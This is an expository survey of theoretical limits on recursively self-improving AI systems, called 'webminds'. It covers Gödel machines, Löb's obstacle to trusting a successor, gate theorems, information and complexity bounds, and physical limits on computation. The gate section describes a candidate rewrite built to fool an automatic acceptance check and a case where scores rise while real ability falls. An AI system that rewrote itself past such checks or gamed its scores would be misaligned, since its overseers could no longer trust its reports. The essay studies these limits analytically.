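The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* (2003), rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. One part of its starting program acts in the world, using any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its starting code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the utility it should maximise, which takes into account the resources that computing uses.

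The proof searcher tries out new programs, each paired with a possible proof. The machine switches to a new program once it proves that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing unchanged. The new program can replace anything, including the proof searcher.

A Gödel machine compares each rewrite with carrying on unchanged, which includes continuing to search for a better rewrite. It therefore does not accept a small gain if waiting for a larger one would yield more utility. For this reason Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, but it is optimal only relative to the machine's axioms, its utility function and the other rewrites its searcher would have found. The result need not be the most intelligent program possible.

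The main limitation comes from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine must skip any improvement it cannot prove beneficial. Schmidhuber is not worried, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". This underrates people, who constantly improve software by trying changes they cannot prove will help.

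Moser, Frolov and colleagues show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) that any system that accepts only proven improvements will miss infinitely many others. This does not impose a ceiling, because infinitely many improvements can remain, just as someone who counts only the even numbers skips infinitely many numbers but never runs out. Whether a Gödel machine could keep improving in this way depends on its axioms and its task.

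### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Proof becomes harder when a webmind replaces the part of itself that reasons. Suppose it acts only when it can prove that an action serves its goal, and it would hand over to a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It cannot check all the successor's proofs in advance, because the successor is built to find new ones. It has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Because the two share their axioms, the webmind would be proving that its own reasoning is sound.

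A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. In the notation of *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), it is:

□(□φ ⇒ φ) ⇒ □φ

By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove the statement "if this system can prove φ, then φ is true", it can also prove φ, whatever statement φ is. A system that could prove all its own proofs sound could prove "if this system can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". It could then prove 0 = 1, which is false, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that its own reasoning is sound.

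*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) applies this to a machine that could rewrite its code to become more intelligent. Such a machine cannot even confirm that the reasoning it used before the change was sound. One way around the problem is to restrict which parts of its code it may rewrite. Another is to choose a successor with weaker axioms, which a stronger system can often prove sound, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

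Löb's theorem limits what an AI system that rewrites its own program can prove about its successor, but it doesn't limit how capable the successor can be. The system can still prove narrower claims, such as that a faster sorting routine always gives the same results as the old one. It can also install a successor without a proof.

Agents that reason with probabilities instead of certainties avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem, which, as Stuart Armstrong observed, does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this observation and sketches proofs that certain agents that maximize expected utility would see no advantage in rewriting their own decision rule. One proof assumes that the world rewards agents only for what they do and never for how they think. Another also assumes that the agent's separate decisions fit together well,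 an assumption the paper calls "bold and unjustifiable". These results are about agents that stay the same, so they don't show that intelligence can grow.

### Testing instead of proving

Today's self-rewriting systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely on tests instead of proofs, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang note in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026). Testing avoids Löb's obstacle but doesn't guarantee that each change is an improvement.

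Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic check can fully restore that guarantee. They call the check a gate, meaning any program that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed rewrite. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. They construct a candidate rewrite that runs the gate on the candidate's own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. The gate therefore either accepts a rewrite that is no better than the current program or rejects a real improvement.

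No gate can therefore accept every improvement and nothing else. Adding randomness to the gate does not help, and hiding its code only makes the candidate it misjudges harder to find. An imperfect gate could still let through a long or even endless series of real improvements. The theorem covers only automatic gates, so it does not apply to one that consults people.

Setting a time limit makes a perfect gate possible, but only for the score within that limit. A candidate that runs the whole gate inside itself runs out of time and scores 0. However, the timed score can rise while real ability falls. Suppose a program can solve all ten tasks in a test, but too slowly to score on any of them. Each rewrite lets the program solve one task in time but leaves it unable to solve another, and the gate approves the rewrite because the timed score goes up. After five rewrites, the timed score has risen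 from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the program can solve at all has fallen from 10 to 5.

Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the test from time to time with a longer limit. If a webmind also rewrites its gate, guarantees about the old improvement process do not carry over to the new one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends checking them again after each rewrite of the gate. Without these precautions, a webmind could stagnate or get worse while its scores rose, but this would be a failure to find improvements that exist, not a ceiling on its level of intelligence.

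### How much information a closed program can gain

Another argument for a ceiling treats intelligence as a kind of information. An object's information content is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, the same K as in the Legg-Hutter measure. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1990) gives the example of a string of n ones. Even a long string of this kind contains little information, because a program of about log n bits can print it.

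The programmer Matt Mahoney applied this idea to self-improvement. Suppose a program uses no random numbers and receives nothing from outside. Anyone with the original code can recreate the program's state after t steps by running the code for t steps. That state therefore contains at most the information in the original code plus the number t, which takes about log₂ t bits to write. A trillion steps add only about 40 bits, as much as five letters of plain text.

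The same reasoning works if t counts rewrites. Roman Yampolskiy reports this version in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), a survey of possible limits. He infers that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

The bound is correct, but the inference fails because information is not the same as skill. *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), a mailing-list post, had made the simpler claim that a machine cannot produce one with more information than itself. Peter de Blanc replied with the example of a machine that copies itself, adding one to a model number each time. Only finitely many machines have no more information than the first, so some machine in this endless series must build one with more information than itself. Yet no machine in the series is better at anything than its parent.

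Skill can also grow with hardly any new information. In the same discussion, Thomas McCabe pointed out that a billion PCs contain little more information than one, but can do far more. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and a learning method, which fit into a short program, and taught itself to play better than any person. Its trained network held millions of numbers, but in principle someone could regenerate them from the short program and its starting data. The skill followed from the rules, but working it out took a great deal of computing.

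Mahoney also argued that an agent that could reliably produce a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart". Yampolskiy gives a similar proof by contradiction. If a program rewrites itself and then solves a problem, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem all along. This argument holds if time does not matter. In practice, the rewrite makes an enormous difference if the original program needs a century to reach the answer and the rewritten version solves each later problem of the same kind in a second.

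The bound does limit what a closed program can know. A webmind cut off from the world could never work out a stranger's long random password, because the password can't be derived from its code. But Mahoney explicitly restricted recursive self-improvement to systems that use no outside information, which excludes machine learning, human education and a webmind that reads the Internet. He estimated that human genes carry about 10 million bits, while the brain they build can learn about a billion.

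Webminds connected only to one another would form one closed program, so new information would have to come from people, instruments and events. Training on a network's own output can also destroy information. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe "model collapse", in which successive models trained on earlier models' output lose variety. AlphaGo Zero probably avoided this because the rules of Go determined who had won each game.

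### Problems that grow too fast

For some problems, the work grows so quickly with size that more compute barely helps. Suppose a webmind has to find the best combination of n yes-or-no choices and has no better method than trying all 2^n. One more choice doubles the work, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more choice in the same time. The table compares this problem with two others where the work grows more slowly.

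| Work for a problem of size n | Largest size at the start | After 20 doublings of compute | After 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 50 | 51,200 | about 56 quadrillion |
| n³ | 50 | about 5,100 | about 540 billion |
| 2^n | 50 | 70 | 150 |

If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps to solve, doubling a computer's power twenty times makes it about a million times as powerful but adds only 20 to the largest size it can handle. For such problems, exponential growth in compute produces only linear growth in the size the webmind can solve. This severely limits the rate of progress, but it sets a fixed upper limit only if compute stops growing, because otherwise the solvable size eventually exceeds any given number.

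Yampolskiy assumes that some problems have answers that can be checked quickly, but that no method finds them quickly in every case. He concludes that programs will only ever solve such problems approximately, and that better results will come from more hardware, not more intelligence.

Better software can help even with problems that take exponentially many steps, so the second conclusion goes too far. If a webmind found a method that took 1.5^n steps instead of 2^n, the same computer could solve problems of size 85 instead of 50, and each doubling of compute would add 1.7 to that size instead of 1. Better software also helps when no method is quick in the worst case, because many useful cases are easier than the worst one. The logic puzzle 3-SAT is one of these hard problems, yet the self-improved program in the Self-Taught Optimizer experiments did far better on it than the original program.

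Approximate answers are often good enough, too. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a Gödel machine looks for the shortest route through a large number of points before a deadline. Its reward is 1 divided by the length of the best route it finds, so a route 1% longer than the shortest possible earns about 99% of the maximum reward. Yampolskiy notes that dividing one's own thinking time optimally among several tasks is also a hard problem of this kind. A webmind would face this problem constantly, but it would probably lose little by settling for a nearly optimal division.

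Uncomputable problems are a firmer barrier, because no program can solve them completely. One is the halting problem, which is to work out, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. A networked AI system cannot solve it completely, however much it rewrites its own programs.

There is no best partial solution to the halting problem. Suppose a program S correctly determines whether some programs eventually stop, and gives no answer for the rest. Someone can write a program D that runs S on D itself, then stops if S answers that D runs forever, and runs forever if S answers that D stops. Either answer would be wrong, so S gives none, and D runs forever because it never gets a result from S. Adding this fact to S produces a better program, but the same argument applies to that program too.

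On this problem, every program can be followed by a better one, as the no-ceiling claim requires. However, each gain may be only the answer to one contrived question. To make the gain, a webmind also has to know that S is never wrong. If S contains all of the webmind's own reasoning, Löb's theorem prevents the webmind from proving this.

### Hall and the universal mind

By 2007, AI researchers had spent half a century trying to build programs that improved themselves, but programs such as Eurisko eventually stopped improving. Critics concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, and called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, agrees that many programs had hit such a limit, but asks whether every possible program must.

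A computer with a few basic abilities and enough memory is universal, meaning it can run any program that any other computer can run. Hall wonders whether minds have a similar threshold, above which a mind could improve itself without limit, and he calls this hypothetical ability universality. Being able to build a machine as intelligent as oneself would not be enough, because each new machine would only match the one before it.

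Hall first considers the case against universality. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and people may have a similar limit they cannot see. People also do not improve themselves exponentially. Learning systems need a bias, a built-in preference for some kinds of explanation. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, so a general learner may be too slow to be useful.

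Hall's case for universality starts from examples of open-ended progress such as evolution, which searches for improvements much as Eurisko did but did not stop improving at single-celled life. Hall also argues from prediction. No program can carry out the ideal method of finding every pattern in a sequence of data, but nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations.

Hall finds the scientific community the most persuasive evidence that universality is possible. Each scientist has a limited memory and a short life, and many get stuck in one way of thinking, but the community can try many biases until one fits. Hall sees no upper bound on what science can learn in the long run, and he concludes that science is an example of universality.

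A network of webminds could work as such a community, so Hall's argument supports linking them. But it doesn't show that intelligence has no ceiling. Scientists have so far found no end to what they can learn, but the same would be true if the end were far away. A community could also keep collecting facts forever without becoming more intelligent.

Hall's comparison with computers suggests a kind of ceiling. A universal computer can compute everything that any later computer can, and later models are only faster or larger. Hall accepts the equivalent for minds, writing that if human intelligence is universal, machines "will differ quantitatively and not qualitatively" from us. On this view, a webmind could learn more and think faster without limit, but it could never understand anything that people could not also learn, given enough time.

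### Yampolskiy's convergence theory

Yampolskiy collects further obstacles that arise when a program tries to understand itself. A squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, and a webmind's complexity might likewise grow faster than its ability to understand itself. He also argues that a program needs all its memory to model itself, which leaves no room for the results. Any extra memory it uses becomes part of what it has to model, so the problem repeats without end.

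The memory argument is weaker than it looks. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use a standard theorem about computation to construct a program that accesses and simulates its own complete code. The mathematician John von Neumann had solved a similar problem for machines that build copies of themselves. Each machine carries a tape that describes it, follows the tape's instructions to build the new machine, and copies the tape too. A program still cannot simulate all of its own activity faster than it runs, but it can study and rewrite one part of itself at a time. The squirrel argument is harder to dismiss, though a network could divide the work of understanding a large program among many members.

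Yampolskiy also conjectures that self-improving systems will end up alike. If intelligence has an upper limit, he reasons, systems with different designs will eventually reach it. They will then shorten their code to gain speed, until all of them arrive at the shortest program with that level of ability, a practical approximation to AIXI. He notes that this might not happen if intelligence has no limit, if several equally short programs reach the limit, or if the systems specialise in different environments.

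This convergence theory assumes a ceiling, so it is not evidence for one. Its inference that shorter code runs faster is also doubtful, because the shortest program for a task is often extremely slow. For example, a program for perfect chess can be very short, but it would take far too long to choose a move. A faster program needs extra code for judging positions and skipping hopeless lines.

If webminds converged on the same program, they would lose one of the main benefits of a network, because identical programs are of little use for checking one another.

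## Limits set by physics

Networked AI systems run on machines that use energy, take up space and send signals no faster than light. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, quotes Schmidhuber on self-improving AI: "The only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power." Both are major limits, and physicists have quantified them.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

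In 1961 Landauer, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it loses information. The minimum for one bit is:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, it is a hundred times lower.

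Erasing a bit produces heat because the laws of motion never merge two different states of an isolated system into one. If a computer resets a bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, the difference between those two cases has to remain somewhere else. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

Today's chips use far more energy than the physical minimum for erasing a bit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that a simple calculation erases about ten bits, so one joule could power at most 3 × 10^19 calculations. Current chips perform about 10^13 per joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement in energy efficiency.

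Reversible computing could go further, because Landauer's minimum applies only to erasure. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its output determines its input. An AND gate loses information because it gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any computation in reversible steps. It can keep a record of its work, copy out the answer, and then run backwards to clear the record without erasing anything.

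In practice, a webmind still has to erase some information. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, points out that correcting an error turns several wrong states into one right state, which loses information. A webmind that observes the world also takes in data that it cannot clear by running its computation backwards, because it cannot reverse the events that produced the data. Landauer's formula therefore limits how much a webmind can correct and erase per joule, but not how many operations it can perform.

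### A speed limit for one kilogram

Reversible computing does not avoid the speed limit that Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, derives from quantum mechanics. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. Every logical operation involves such a change, so:

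maximum operations per second = 2E/(πħ)

One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules of energy (E = mc²), which limits it to about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors does not raise the total speed, because each processor has less energy and runs more slowly.

With chips at today's efficiency, a data centre drawing 100 megawatts could perform about 10^21 calculations a second. If each calculation counts as one operation, reaching Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of matter would take about 99 doublings, or roughly a century at one doubling a year. The data centre weighs far more than a kilogram, so its limit is higher, but even using the entire Earth would add only another 82 doublings.

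### A limit on memory

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information a region of space can hold:

I ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

Here, I is the number of bits, E is the energy in the region, R is its radius and c is the speed of light. The limit exists because quantum uncertainty makes it impossible to tell apart states that are too similar, so a finite region with finite energy has only finitely many distinguishable states.

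For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram in that volume could actually store far less, about 2 × 10^31 bits. *Pigs in Cyberspace* estimates that the equivalent of a human brain would fit in less than 10^15 bits, so by Lloyd's estimate the litre could hold more than 20 quadrillion such equivalents.

A memory limit, unlike the speed limit, bears directly on whether there is a ceiling on the level of intelligence a system can reach. A machine with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states, so it can hold only finitely many different programs. On any scale that gives each program a finite score, at least one must have the highest score. A networked AI system confined to a fixed region with fixed energy has limited memory, so its intelligence has a ceiling, even if nobody can calculate where it is. The system could improve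 forever only if it kept expanding.

### Why real machines would stop far short

To reach the limit for one kilogram, a laptop-sized computer would have to turn all its matter into energy and still control it. Lloyd calculates that its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, much like a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the total output of the Sun.

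A computer made of ordinary matter might store one bit on each atomic nucleus and perform about 10^40 operations a second per kilogram, which is 63 doublings from 10^21 rather than 99. It would have to be almost perfectly reversible, because if every operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Gravity may lower the limits further. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives bounds for a one-kilogram computer that are a thousand times tighter than Lloyd's for parallel work and a billion times tighter for sequential work.

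Bigger machines are harder to cool, because the heat they produce grows with their volume but they can radiate it only from their surface. By Sandberg's formula, the surface of a solid ball that produced one kilowatt per cubic metre would reach 1,000 kelvin at a radius of about 170 metres. Separate radiators would help but would also spread the machine out.

Sandberg also sketches a much larger machine, a diamond-like ball 9,000 kilometres in radius with nearly twice the mass of the Earth. Kept at 4 kelvin, it could radiate enough heat to erase 2.6 × 10^32 bits a second. He estimates that it would perform about 10^49 operations a second, so it could erase only one bit for every 40 quadrillion operations. The whole machine would be slower than the theoretical limit for a single kilogram. Sandberg thinks his estimate could be up to a trillion times too low, but even then the machine would perform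 only about 10^36 operations a second per kilogram.

### Signal delay

Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth. Sandberg compares such delays by dividing the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time one of its parts takes to complete a basic step. This ratio is about 1 for the human brain, and would be about 67 million for a webmind that spans the Earth and whose parts complete a step every nanosecond.

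A person's mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be up to about 30,000 kilometres across before signal delays slowed it down. A faster mind would have to be proportionally smaller to avoid these delays.

| Speed of thought compared with a person's | Largest size before delays slow the whole mind | Thinking time that fits into 67 milliseconds |
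|---|---|---|
| The same | 30,000 km | 0.067 seconds |
| 1,000 times | 30 km | about a minute |
| 1 million times | 30 m | 19 hours |
| 1 billion times | 3 cm | 2 years |

A mind larger than this must either think more slowly as a whole or split into parts that work partly on their own. Sandberg notes that the brain does some of both. Fast, low-level systems handle much of perception and movement, and slower systems step in when needed. He suggests that a larger mind could have more such levels, with the highest running very slowly.

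Parts that wait a long time for messages may also diverge. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* cites early human history, when news took months to cross a continent. New ideas arose in local groups faster than they could spread, so languages split into dialects and cultures into subcultures. Fast webminds on opposite sides of the Earth could diverge in the same way. This would weaken the premise that each webmind's gains reach all the others, though it might also make their mistakes less alike.

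A system can be packed into one place only up to a certain size. A solid diamond ball with a radius of more than about 9,800 kilometres would collapse under its own weight, so larger systems have to be less dense or find some other support. A network that keeps growing will face longer and longer delays. These delays limit how fast the mind as a whole can think, but they do not prevent a slow, very large mind from eventually finding answers that no smaller one could.

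### Why exponential growth cannot last

A network that starts on Earth and expands for a time t can reach no further than ct, the distance light travels in that time, so the region within reach is at most a sphere of volume (4/3)π(ct)³. Matter is spread fairly evenly on the largest scales, so the amount within reach grows at most as the cube of time. Each kilogram of matter can perform only a limited number of operations per second, so in the long run the network's total compute cannot grow faster than the cube of time either.

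Any exponential eventually overtakes a cube, as this table shows for a quantity that doubles once per unit of time.

| Time | Exponential (2^t) | Cube (t³) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 8,000 |
| 50 | about 10^15 | 125,000 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 1 million |

Slower exponential growth would still overtake cubic growth, but later. Under cubic growth, compute doubles each time the total expansion time increases by 26%. A network would need another 260 years to double its compute after expanding for 1,000 years, and another 260,000 years after expanding for a million.

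Ord describes growth beyond the solar system as "slow and cubic" and notes that the Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in our galaxy. Going from one star to 200 billion takes fewer than 38 doublings. A network that had used up the solar system and kept doubling every year would therefore need the whole galaxy within four decades, but light takes tens of thousands of years to cross it.

This argument rules out endless exponential growth in compute. It does not establish a fixed upper limit, because cubic growth also eventually exceeds any given number.

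### A finite total in an accelerating universe

Even cubic growth may have to end. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating at its present rate, a signal sent from Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Krauss and Starkman calculated how much computing this would leave in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004). They imagined machines spreading out at nearly the speed of light, turning the matter they find into energy and beaming it home. Because the expansion carries matter away and weakens the beams, only about 3.5 × 10^67 joules could ever arrive.

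An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature, about 3 × 10^−30 kelvin by their figures, and a computer has to keep using energy to stay colder than that. At that temperature, Landauer's formula gives the energy needed to process a bit as about 2.6 × 10^−53 joules. Dividing the available energy by this amount gives a total of 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the whole of the future. A network that did its computing far from home and sent back only the results would process about a sixth as much.

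For comparison, Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the universe has performed at most 10^120 operations so far. If each operation processes one bit, a network that started at 10^21 operations a second and doubled its speed every year would use up Krauss and Starkman's total in about 300 years. They estimate that Moore's law, the chip industry's much slower historical doubling of computing power, could continue for at most 600 years.

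The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to think forever on finite energy. As the universe cools, each thought could use less energy than the last, and if the energy per thought fell fast enough, a finite supply would power infinitely many thoughts. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) explains that this plan fails if the accelerated expansion continues. The universe would eventually stop cooling, so the minimum energy needed to erase a bit would stop falling too.

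Reversible computing is a more promising way around the limit, since it need not erase bits. But Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that any mind with a finite memory must erase something to make room for new thoughts, and that only finitely many different computations are possible with finite information. A perfectly reversible webmind might run forever, but it would end up repeating itself, which would not make it more intelligent.

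The figure of 10^120 depends on the acceleration staying constant. If it grew stronger, the total would be much smaller, and if it faded, this calculation would no longer apply. In their earlier paper, Krauss and Starkman argue that any civilisation can collect only finite energy and information, however the universe expands. They make an exception for possible exotic effects of strong gravity, which nobody yet understands well.

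### From computing to intelligence

A limit on compute caps a webmind's intelligence only if the capability it gets from each operation is also limited. If its total capability is the number of operations multiplied by the capability per operation, better software can keep raising that total after the number of operations has stopped growing.

A machine with finite memory has an upper limit on intelligence because it can hold only finitely many different programs. This does not establish how high the limit is, and the available estimates are rough. Forethought estimates that software could improve about 10^12-fold and the energy efficiency of chips about 10^6-fold. Making more chips could multiply these gains by 10^5 with the energy available on Earth, or by 10^14 with the Sun's entire output. Together these allow a gain of between 10^23-fold and 10^32-fold. The software estimate is based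 on comparisons with human learning, not on a law of physics.

In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy calls the amount of matter in the universe "a definite theoretical upper limit on achievable intelligence". In *Limiting factor to the Intelligence Singularity?*, Resch (2023) draws a similar conclusion from Lloyd's bounds on speed and memory. Both infer a limit on intelligence from bounds on a given amount of matter, but a network that could keep gathering matter forever would have no fixed maximum. However, if Krauss and Starkman are right that the total energy and information are finite, only finitely many different computations could ever take place, and the claim that webminds have no upper limit would be false as stated.

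Many people who expect an intelligence explosion can accept a physical limit on intelligence without changing their forecasts. Loosemore and Goertzel defend a gain of 100 to 1,000 times over human intelligence, and they note that Good never argued that improvement would continue without limit. If intelligence grew in proportion to compute, a thousandfold gain would take ten doublings of compute, out of the 99 that separate a large data centre from the physical limit for a one-kilogram computer.

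There is good reason not to expect physical limits to stop machines near the human level, but other limits could be much closer. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives the example of Dunbar's number, the 100 to 250 stable relationships that people seem able to maintain, and suggests that intelligence may have similar limits because of its complexity. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that people are already close to such a limit, but little reason to assume that it is far above the human level.

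A physical limit far above current levels can still be reached soon if growth is fast enough. For example, 99 doublings take 99 years at one a year, but just over eight years at one a month. Anyone forecasting faster growth in webminds therefore has to account for physical limits sooner.
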